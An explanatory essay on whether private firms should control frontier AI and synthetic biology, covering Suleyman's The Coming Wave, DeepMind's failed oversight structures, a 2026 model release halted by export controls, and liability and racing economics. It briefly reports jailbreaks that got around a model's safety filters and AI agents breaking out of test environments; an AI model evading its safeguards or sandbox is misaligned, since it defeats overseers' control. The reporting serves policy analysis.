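# Should Private Companies Control Frontier AI and Synthetic Biology? The Case Against and the Main Replies

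## What private control means and who has it now

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and make much of the custom DNA that biologists use. In both fields the firms largely decide for themselves what to make and whom to supply. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, brought the case against this arrangement to a wide public in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), arguing that profit-seeking firms should not be the main governors of technologies this powerful. Others reply that markets, liability law, open publication and competition handle the danger better than a state or an international agency would.

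### Two general-purpose technologies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* explains that the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term in this sense. To make such a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text, computer code and other data through specialised chips, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so most leading developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. Others release models with open weights, publishing the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them.

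Synthetic biology means designing and building new organisms, or redesigning existing ones. An engineer writes a sequence of DNA's four chemical letters on a computer, obtains a molecule with that sequence and puts it into a cell, which makes whatever the sequence encodes. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* gives the example of Antheia, a company that uses engineered yeast to brew thebaine, a starting material for the overdose drug Narcan, in 116,000-litre batches. One batch yields enough thebaine for roughly 100 million doses.

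People discuss the two fields together partly because both have so many uses. The American company Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that one customer had used its new model to rework 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. The same underlying model proposed hypotheses in molecular biology that Anthropic's scientists thought worth testing in the laboratory. In biology, researchers have grown or tried to grow products as different as medicines, carpet fibres and rocket propellant. A rule about one product does little to control such a technology, because the same underlying skill can be used for good or harm. Anthropic tested the model on a step in designing adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The model beat specialist protein models without being trained for the task, and the company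 acknowledged that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Both fields are also getting cheaper, though biology unevenly. In June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for its new model, less than half the price of the restricted model it had offered in April. By November the new model's successor cost $8, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In biology, the publicly funded Human Genome Project pushed manufacturers to build machines that read DNA as cheaply as possible, and a British firm now sells a reader that plugs into a USB port. Writing DNA has lagged. Stanford University's reviewers found only modest improvement over the past decade in commercial services that make gene-length pieces.

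AI now speeds up biological design as well. Of the antibodies that the AI model Chai-2 designed from scratch in 2025, 16 per cent worked, against under 1 per cent for laboratory methods that screen thousands or millions of candidates. Evo 2, a model trained on natural DNA, has generated whole virus genomes, some of which were viable when researchers built them. Anthropic reported that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Testing has not kept pace with design, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a wholly new sequence will do without trying it in a laboratory.

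### What "control" covers

Control can mean three things. The first is ownership, or who holds the shares and takes the profit. The second is the power to decide whether to train a model, how to restrict it and whom to give it to or, in biology, whether to make a given piece of DNA and ship it. The third, which in some cases nobody has, is the power to block a release against the developer's wishes or to withdraw a product afterwards. Strictly, private control means that a company's owners and managers decide what to build, test and release, within the general law. Under public control, a government or an international body can approve or stop development and release, or carry them out itself.

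A company can remain privately owned while other parts of control pass to the state. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how Chinese officials steer private AI firms through model registration, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power, and so have little need to seize them. In the United States, according to the article, the contest is more about who may declare a model safe enough to release than about who owns the companies.

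A company's power to stop the use of its product also depends on how it releases the product. A developer can switch off a model that runs on servers it controls, but it cannot recall weights it has published, just as a DNA supplier cannot recall a molecule that a customer has already copied. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

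### A scale of control

Most proposals fall somewhere on a scale of six levels.

| Level | What it means for a developer or supplier | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | It publishes its own rules or agrees to outside tests, and may change its mind | The company |
| Disclosure duties | The law obliges it to report test results, incidents or large projects | The company, with officials informed |
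| Licensing | It needs official approval before it carries out a given activity | The licensing authority |
| Public-private partnership | It stays in private hands but works under state contracts, security rules, equity stakes or vetoes | Company and state, as the terms provide |
| State ownership | The state owns it or takes over its main decisions | The government |
| International body | It answers to an organisation that several states have set up | That body, as far as its members obey it |

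The order is only approximate. A licensing authority that approves every application has less control than a partner with a veto, and an international body might only collect reports. Writers on AI often call the closer kinds of partnership "soft nationalisation".

American policy has moved up and down this scale within three years. In 2023 President Biden imposed a disclosure duty, requiring developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. New York and California have passed their own laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 stays at the voluntary level. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury and two security agencies decide which models count as "covered", based on their cyber capabilities, and design a voluntary framework for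 them. Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to create licences or permits for AI models. In the same month, though, he floated public equity stakes in the leading AI companies, which would amount to partnership. At the top of the scale, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, as a model for AI, though AI has no such body.

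### Who builds what in December 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a count of notable AI models by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 models from 2025, industry produced 87 and universities produced one on their own. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and many are well behind the frontier, so the figures are a better measure of who is active than of who is ahead. The strongest models on general sale in December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese firms build the best open-weight models but are some months behind.

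Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough for release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An Anthropic mathematician used one unreleased version to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The outside evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and the commentator Zvi pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this estimate concerned an internal model, not the one on sale. A government that reviews only releases would miss these models and what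 companies do with them.

Made-to-order DNA comes mostly from central factories, which in Western countries depend on private capital. Twist Bioscience is one maker. Another, Ansa Biotechnologies, uses enzymes to build pieces up to 50,000 letters long, enough for several genes. Enzymes may eventually let laboratories make DNA on their own benches, so there would be no factory order for anyone to check. Stanford University's reviewers think this would take large, sustained investment.

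Biology differs most from AI in how its research is funded. Governments pay for a large part of basic biological research, mainly through grants to universities, and they can attach conditions to those grants. Even so, the Stanford University review argues that the United States has relied too heavily on private investors for foundational work in synthetic biology. It says these investors want revenue quickly, so young companies go to market too early and fail. The review suggests that making biology a general manufacturing technology might take $100 billion of foundational research over twenty years, and that nobody is coordinating this effort. China has invested strategically for two decades, and its researchers published nearly 350 of the most-cited synthetic biology papers of 2023, compared with 41 from the United States.

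### One model release

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how decisions about a frontier model are divided between its developer and outsiders. Anthropic chose to train the model and wrote the tests that mattered most. It judged that the model fell short of the company's own threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Outsiders tested the model at Anthropic's invitation. In a brief trial, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a "universal jailbreak", a technique that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards.

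Anthropic then made two versions of the model. Fable 5, for the public, had filters that sent questions about cybersecurity and most questions about biology to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters off, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure firms through a programme that Anthropic ran with the US government. Anthropic set the price and released both versions on 9 June.

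Three days later the government used a power few had expected it to use. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters that made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. In a statement, the company objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*). According to Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

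Anthropic complied anyway. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter, which stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that government researchers tested it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although four weeks earlier the president had disclaimed any power to require approval.

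In June, a cabinet department proved able to stop a release, although Anthropic's ownership had not changed and no new law had passed. Lawyers questioned whether export controls, the legal basis for this power, can govern access to a model at all. Even so, at the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model only to partners the administration had approved. Testing before release remained voluntary. Anthropic later declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 in advance, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute was again among the testers for the November version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

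### One DNA order

An order for DNA draws far less notice. Suppose a university biologist wants a gene that exists in no living thing. She designs the sequence on a computer, perhaps with an AI model's help. Her funder and her university may restrict what she works on, but usually nobody outside the laboratory approves the design. She submits it on a supplier's website. The supplier decides whether to fill the order, and may first check the sequence and the customer for signs of danger, largely under its own rules. If its staff see no problem, the supplier makes the molecule in days to weeks and sends it by express delivery. The biologist can then copy it in bacteria as often as she likes.

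Government officials do not normally see the genetic sequences that customers order. A government can restrict particular pathogens or prosecute misuse afterwards, but in practice only the supplier can stop an order before delivery. A customer turned away by one supplier can try another.

### Where the two sides part

Almost everyone in this debate accepts some rules. After protesting against the June controls, Anthropic wrote that rules for releasing models "should be codified in strong regulation" and bind all frontier developers equally. People who defend private control generally accept courts and liability for harm, and many accept audits and duties to disclose. The dispute is over who decides when a company thinks a product is safe enough and a public authority does not. Critics of private control would let the authority decide, because the company collects the profit while other people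 bear much of the harm. Defenders would let the company decide, because it knows the technology better and can be made to pay for damage, or would spread the technology so widely that nobody holds a veto.

Governments are not always more cautious than companies, and a government that can block a release may also be able to make a company drop a safeguard. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

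## Suleyman's argument in The Coming Wave

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* as an insider. He founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014, and he left Google in 2022 to start Inflection AI, another AI company. When the book came out in September 2023, Inflection had raised over a billion dollars and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers.

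Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* with the British writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar. Its central idea is containment, which they define as the ability to monitor, curtail, control "and potentially even close down" technologies. They titled the first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and a late one "Containment Must Be Possible". In most of the book, they try to explain why the first title is true and what would have to change for the second to be true as well.

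### The argument in six steps

1. Useful technologies spread. Almost every important invention since stone tools has become cheaper and easier to use and has then reached more and more people. Inventors lose control early. Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, gives the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and was horrified that most buyers just wanted to play music.

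2. AI and synthetic biology come next, and four features make them harder to hold back than earlier technologies. They are omni-use, since one tool serves a vast range of purposes. They hyper-evolve: more of the work happens in software, where designs change quickly. Their impact is asymmetric, so a small group, or one engineered virus, can damage a whole society. And they are increasingly autonomous, able to act or learn with less human supervision.

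3. Strong incentives push both technologies forward. Governments fear falling behind rivals, companies expect enormous profits, and researchers work in an open culture spread across many countries. Nobody can halt the process by dropping out of it.

4. The nation-state, the institution best placed to contain technology, is getting weaker. Citizens let the state monopolise force, and in return they expect order and public services. Suleyman calls this the grand bargain. New kinds of violence, a flood of misinformation, disappearing jobs and catastrophic accidents will strain it. Power will also concentrate and scatter at once, as vast companies and authoritarian governments grow while small groups become able to live outside the usual social structures.

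5. Societies therefore face a dilemma. If they leave the technologies open, somebody may eventually cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. If they clamp down hard enough to prevent one, they may end up watching everyone all the time. Giving up the technologies is no escape, because stagnant societies tend to collapse and because people need the medicines and clean energy that the technologies could bring.

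6. What remains is a "narrow path" between openness and closure. Suleyman thinks the chance of staying on it shrinks as the technologies get cheaper and more powerful, but he concludes that humanity has to try.

The last step, that containment must be possible, does not follow from the other five. Those five are reasons to expect containment to fail, and the last expresses how bad failure would be. Suleyman admits that no one yet has a plan, and writes that he would like nothing more than for someone to prove him wrong about how hard containment is.

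He also allows exceptions to the rule that technologies spread, which makes his position subtler than the wave image suggests. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, judges whether a technology can be contained by asking whether it has one use or many, whether its price is falling, whether a safe substitute exists, and whether it gives a country a big strategic advantage. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer alternatives were available. Chemical weapons bring few military advantages and many drawbacks. Fighter jets have never become cheap as transistors have.

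AI does badly on nearly all of these questions because it has countless uses, is mostly software, and is getting cheaper, while the strategic gain from leading in it is huge. Containment is easier for now because advanced chips require rare machines and specialised knowledge, and there are still few skilled synthetic biologists. Suleyman expects these limits to help only in the near term, so his case for acting early depends heavily on them.

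Suleyman's main scene about biology is a university seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor, whom he does not name, described DNA synthesisers that would fit on a bench in a garage and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and told the audience that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The claim depends on the assumption that someone with the DNA can turn it into a working pathogen and spread it, which researchers have since tried to measure. Suleyman tells the story mainly for the audience's reaction. He and the others squirmed, raised hopeful objections and went out for pizza. He calls this habit of looking away from frightening conclusions "pessimism aversion".

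### Ten steps towards containment

The final chapter of the argument sets out ten measures, which widen from computer code and DNA to international treaties. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs go through all ten in their review, Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave*:

1. Technical safety: far more money for safety engineering in AI and biology, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audits: checks that safety measures work as their makers intend.
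3. Choke points: slowing development where a few suppliers control something essential, for instance through export controls on chips.
4. Makers: critics who help to build the technology instead of commenting from outside.
5. Businesses: companies that combine profit with a social purpose.
6. Governments: states that build technology, set standards and employ their own experts.
7. Alliances: international agreements comparable to the nuclear treaties.
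8. Culture: real commitment to safety among the people who work on these technologies.
9. Movements: public pressure for containment.
10. Coherence: making the other nine reinforce one another.

The proposals on businesses and governments bear most directly on who should control the technology.

Suleyman wants companies to write their purpose into their legal structure, so that the purpose survives when it costs money. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, which is a mild version of this. Directors of such a company have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, but outsiders gain no veto. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he pointed to such structures as evidence that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the heads of older social media and technology companies.

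Inflection's history shows how little a public purpose in a company's charter can guarantee. In 2024 Suleyman left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, and most of Inflection's staff moved with him. A charter does not bind people who leave the company, and a few dozen people can account for most of an AI company's value.

Suleyman argues that a state that only writes rules will not understand what it is regulating, so it should build some technology itself and hire people who can. He also wants licensing. He told Axios that aircraft had become "unbelievably safe" thanks to "an extremely strict licensing regime", and that governments could apply at home the thinking behind export controls on China, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

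In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Suleyman named the rules he would make compulsory first. Developers would have to submit to audits of the size of their models. Models would have to meet a standard that stops them from coaching people to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Nobody could use them for electioneering, even if voters lost some useful information as a result.

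In September 2023, Suleyman saw no "real harm at this stage", though he preferred acting too early to acting too late. He told Axios that companies would welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time. That month he also told 80,000 Hours that Inflection alone would reach that size within 18 months. On his own forecast, the time for government to step in would have come by early 2025, but testing before release is still voluntary in the United States.

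Suleyman doubts that regulation could contain these technologies even if it came on time. Laws do not stop determined criminals or accidents, and governments still have a strategic motive to own the technologies they want to restrain. He cites China, which has some of the strictest rules on civilian AI but, according to Western defence officials he has spoken to, accepts no meaningful limits on military uses. Suleyman concludes that no government or group of governments can contain these technologies alone, and that containment needs partnership between the public and private sectors.

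### Oversight inside Google

Suleyman's proposal for new kinds of company grew out of his own failed attempts to create one. He told 80,000 Hours that he spent much of his ten years at DeepMind trying to make outside oversight central to how the company was run. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said, although he thought Google was fairly well-intentioned.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they made an ethics and safety board a condition of the deal. Currier (2019), in *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council, But The Mysterious AI Ethics Board*, quotes a Forbes report that the board "remains shrouded in mystery". The public did not hear of any case in which the board overruled Google.

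The next attempt was public and brief. Walker (2019) announced Google's council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. It was meant to consider questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees published an open letter calling for her removal over views they described as anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant (Fortune, 2019), and 2,476 employees signed it (Council on Foreign Relations, 2019). By 4 April Google had added a note to its announcement, saying that the council could not work "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it.

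Suleyman's memory of the episode differs slightly from the record. He spoke of nine members, but Google named eight, as Exeter College's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019) confirms. He recalled the council lasting a week, but it lasted nine days. He blamed "cancel culture" and called the outcome a travesty after two years of preparation. He did not mention that critics also objected to a second member, Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company and had worked on American military projects.

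His broader point is stronger. Any panel that represented the public, in America or worldwide, would include people whose opinions many Google employees find offensive. In this case, staff who thought they were defending ethics pushed against outside scrutiny, and executives then ended it because they decided it was not worth the trouble. Even if the council had survived, it would have been weak. By Suleyman's own account, its members could not block a technology or investigate beyond their brief, and they saw only what the company chose to show them.

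The most ambitious plan was to make DeepMind partly independent of Google. Suleyman and his colleagues designed what he calls a "global interest company", structured as a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form usually without shareholders. It would have had to consider everyone its decisions affected, and its charter would have committed it to developing AI safely and let it spend much of its income on scientific and social goals. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) excerpts a Wall Street Journal report that the founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on.

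According to Suleyman, Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped the plan because it was worried by what had happened to the council. The dates suggest that this was at most part of the reason. Google called off the talks in April 2021, two years after the council collapsed, and the Journal described the decision as part of a wider effort by big technology companies to increase their control over AI research. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, reports that lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years, and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind become independent. After the talks ended, Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

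Two years later, Google brought DeepMind closer still by merging it with Brain, its other main AI research group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, describe the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind in the AI race.

These episodes involve only one company, and much of the detail comes from Suleyman, whose plans it rejected. But reports from the time confirm the main events, and in each case Google could limit or withdraw the oversight it had agreed to, because no outside body had a legal right to enforce it. The new company would have come closest to creating such a right, but it would still have been a private body, with $1 billion of private money from Hoffman.

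Mallaby's account also suggests that corporate ownership did not simply make DeepMind less responsible. Google's money let DeepMind's scientists do basic research without worrying much about revenue, and Hassabis told Axios that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about advertising. OpenAI, which had no rich parent company and projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, was testing ads.

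### Proliferation before ownership

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman proposes licences, audits and more technical skill inside government. He does not call for the state to take over AI companies, though people often cite the book as a case against corporate ownership of AI. When 80,000 Hours asked him whether Inflection was speeding up the race he warned about, he answered that "the primary threat to the nation-state is the proliferation of power". He called centralised power "equally bad" because it can lead to authoritarian rule, but did not explain how it could be equally bad if proliferation is the primary threat.

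This ranking explains his views on open-weight models. Social media, he said, gave anyone the reach that only a publisher once had, and publishers had usually been licensed and could be held to account. Open release of much stronger models would spread the ability to act in the same way, and could give individuals something like the power of organisations or even states. He was talking about future models, and thought Meta's 2023 release of the open-weight model Llama 2 was a good thing that added no material risk of catastrophe. He also accepted the rebuttal that controlling open models would be like trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands, but thought people still had to discuss it.

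One of Suleyman's assumptions has since proved wrong. In 2023 he was "pretty confident" that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years, but the gap is now a matter of months. Governments therefore have much less time to prepare for each new capability before everyone has it, which strengthens his worry and makes his remedy harder to carry out.

Suleyman called his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest", because a rule against releasing powerful models openly would protect companies that had already raised a great deal of money, including his own. He said he still believed he was right and hoped that others would make the argument too. This conflict does not make his argument false, but it is a reason to scrutinize a licensing proposal from a company that could afford the licence, especially since critics of open release and defenders of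 open competition disagree on this point.

### Whether the premises count against private firms

Suleyman's premises support outside control of frontier developers more clearly than taking control away from private firms. If technologies spread regardless of who invents them, moving a laboratory from a company to a ministry will not stop the spread. If the main danger is that thousands of people get hold of a capability, a few large firms that guard their model weights are easier to supervise than many small ones. Concentrated private ownership then looks like part of the solution, provided that someone supervises the owners.

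The four features support different conclusions about who should have control. Asymmetric impact means a developer's mistake can harm millions of people who had no say in it, and autonomy means the danger may arise during training, before there is a product for customers or courts to judge. Both are reasons to give an outside authority some power over development. Because the tools have so many uses, that authority would have to examine the underlying model as well as each product. But hyper-evolution favours company control, because the company sees the newest model first and can change its safeguards faster than a legislature can amend a law.

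Of the three incentives, only profit is specific to firms. An open research culture drives universities, and rivalry between countries drives governments at least as hard as profit drives firms, so a state laboratory with no profit motive could still race. Suleyman expects "state and non-state actors" alike to take risks that affect everyone. His argument has a further difficulty, because he asks governments to take on licensing, auditing and treaty-making just as he says the nation-state is weakening and losing the capacity for them. He replies that governments must rebuild that capacity, which may be right, but he hopes rather than shows that they can.

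Suleyman's premises are strongest as an argument against relying on voluntary restraint. He defended Inflection's large training runs partly by arguing that other companies would build such models anyway, so abstaining would achieve nothing. Any developer can say the same, and if they all do, nobody stops. The obvious solution is a licence that binds every developer at once, and his defence of Inflection supports this better than anything he says about the good character of AI leaders. He also argued that being in the industry gave him influence, but the safety commitments that Inflection and six other companies signed at the White House in 2023 were voluntary.

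To conclude from this that private firms should not have the final say, a critic must also show that firms profit from risks that others bear and that a public authority would decide better. Suleyman's experience at Google gives some support to a related claim, that a company will not reliably restrain itself, but it doesn't show whether a ministry would have done better with DeepMind.

### What reviewers said

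A reviewer in Diplomatic Courier found the ten steps "generally sensible" and agreed, for instance, that more people should work on safety. Mitcham and Fuchs were harsher, finding the book informative and bold but "ultimately unsatisfying". They said that professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic. That criticism is fair of the opening chapter, where Suleyman writes of "a single, seemingly immutable law". It applies less to his list of questions about which technologies can be contained, since he assumes there that some can.

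Their objections to the remedies are more serious. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The Apollo programme had a definite goal, and everyone could tell when it had succeeded. Making AI safe across many countries seems to them more like ending poverty, because people disagree even about what would count as a solution. They also ask whether any country or international body could detect a dangerous AI project and stop it, and whether the world would accept the European Union or the United States as its model. They wonder in *Issues in Science and Technology* whether Suleyman is showing the pessimism aversion he warns against.

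The reviewers also question Suleyman's use of "we". He repeatedly says what "we" must do, but the word can mean the authors, engineers, the West or all of humanity. He concedes that no such group exists and proposes to build one. This gap is a bigger problem for his argument than any weakness in the metaphor, because a plan that relies on a nonexistent group has the same problem as the claim that containment must be possible. The reviewers do acknowledge that lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to act on his proposals about governments and treaties.

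Synthetic biology is one of the book's two core technologies, but it gets much less space than AI, with a chapter of 13 pages against 28. Mitcham and Fuchs treat the book as one about AI. Most of the institutions Suleyman discusses, from public benefit corporations to model audits, fit AI developers, but DNA suppliers would need different rules.

### From Inflection to Microsoft

In 2023 Suleyman distinguished the near-term danger of people misusing AI from the danger of a model that was itself a threat because it had escaped human control, which he thought was about a decade away. By a decade he meant the "medium term", not a precise date, but he still gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some existential threat within that time. He thought talk of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, had seriously distracted policy debates and put officials off, although he agreed that ten times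 as many people should work on aligning AI systems with human aims.

He was also more confident than most specialists that people would stay in charge. He told Axios that AI runs on chips and cables and that the internet is well policed. In a survey for Axios of 213 AI experts, only 19 per cent were confident that humans would keep control.

Suleyman said the danger would come sooner if developers designed models to act autonomously by default, setting their own goals and using whatever tools they find, or let models improve themselves by rewriting their code and retraining. He said Inflection worked on neither and promised to step back from both when the time came. Both have moved faster than a ten-year horizon suggested. By 2026 AI agents were in wide use, and some had broken out of their developers' test environments. AI was also speeding up AI research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic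 indicated. No AI has caused the kind of catastrophe he had in mind, so his forecast could still prove right, but the warning signs he listed arrived within three years.

Suleyman's own goals have also changed. In 2023 he said of Inflection, "We're not trying to build a superintelligence." He is now trying to build one as chief executive of Microsoft AI. On his website, he calls his aim "Humanist Superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. This aim reflects the concern for human control that runs through *The Coming Wave*, but it doesn't settle who could stop Microsoft if the company misjudged how to serve people. He is pursuing it at one of the world's largest companies, without the independent legal structure that he and his co-founders once wanted for DeepMind.

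## Why private firms may take too much risk and hold too much power

Suleyman's warnings count against private control only if companies' interests differ from everyone else's, or if companies should not be making such decisions at all. Critics argue both. Their economic argument is that a firm keeps much of the reward from a dangerous product but bears little of the harm, so it takes risks that are bad for society as a whole. Their political argument is that whoever makes decisions that affect everyone should be accountable to everyone, however able or well-meaning they are. Writers often treat the two as one argument, though either could be right without the other.

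### A profitable release that leaves people worse off

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm is deciding whether to release a new model. The release would earn the firm $20 billion and give users benefits worth $10 billion more than they pay. It would also have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. If that happened, the firm could pay at most $1 trillion, which is everything it has.

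| | The firm | Everyone, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | +$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| Extra benefit to users | none | +$10 billion |
| Expected harm | −$5 billion (0.5% of $1 trillion) | −$50 billion (0.5% of $10 trillion) |
| Expected result | **+$15 billion** | **−$20 billion** |

No court can make the firm pay more money than it has, so the firm leaves nine-tenths of the harm out of its decision and releases the model. It does this even though it has the odds exactly right, and nobody in it has to be unusually greedy.

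Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines as lacking the assets to compensate victims fully. The legal economist Steven Shavell worked out that such a firm will disregard any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his reasoning to start-ups selling AI legal advice, which have so little money that a modest lawsuit could ruin them. A giant company is also judgment-proof if the harm it could cause exceeds its assets.

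Limited liability further protects the owners, because a shareholder can lose no more than the amount invested. If the company's money runs out, victims cannot claim the shareholders' savings. The $1 trillion in the example is also generous as an estimate of what the company could pay. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion or more in September 2026, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, but a valuation is the price investors put on the shares, and they would pay far less the day after a disaster.

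The same gap distorts spending on precautions. Suppose that $5 billion of extra testing would cut the chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. The testing would remove $40 billion of expected harm and turn the release from a net loss for society into a net gain of $15 billion. But it would save the firm only $4 billion in expected damages, so the firm skips it.

Economists have found that the possibility of bankruptcy can also encourage care, because money a firm has already spent on care can't be lost to claimants. Shavell accepts that this could in theory make a firm with few assets too careful. In the example, though, the firm has only a 0.5 per cent chance of losing everything, so each dollar of care effectively costs it 99.5 cents, while it still ignores 90 per cent of the harm.

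### The benefits a firm does not collect

Firms also don't get paid for much of the good they do. A company that sells a useful model cannot charge for every illness people cure or every business they start with it. On this view, private firms may release too little, and more liability would make them release even less.

In the example, this objection works if the firm has to pay for all the harm and the chance of disaster is between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. The firm would then withhold the model because it ignores the users' $10 billion gain, even though society as a whole would benefit from its release. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites benefits of this kind as a reason to keep insurance affordable for frontier developers, and proposes strict but capped liability like that used for nuclear power. Insurance is one of several remedies that defenders of private control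 propose.

With liability capped at $1 trillion, however, the firm goes ahead at any chance of disaster up to 2 per cent, nearly seven times the highest chance at which the release is worthwhile for society as a whole. At a 0.5 per cent chance, the release would be worthwhile for society only if users gained more than $30 billion, instead of $10 billion, which may well be true of most releases. The economic argument applies only when the possible harm is far larger than the firm's assets, its probability is more than negligible, and managers broadly follow expected profit. It does not apply to ordinary software, where a firm can pay for any likely damage.

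DNA suppliers fit the pattern on a smaller scale. A supplier may earn a few hundred dollars from an order and would go bankrupt long before it had paid for an epidemic the order caused. But a single order matters much less to its income than a flagship model does to an AI company's, so refusing a suspicious customer costs it little. Checking all the harmless orders costs more, and a supplier that checks thoroughly has to compete with others that may not.

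### Racing to the precipice

Competition can make a firm take more risk than it would without rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of this.

Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

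Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its AI slightly more likely to fail. The two effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which leaves a 1 − *µ*/(*en*) chance of disaster. If *µ*/(*en*) exceeds 1, teams choose complete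 safety.

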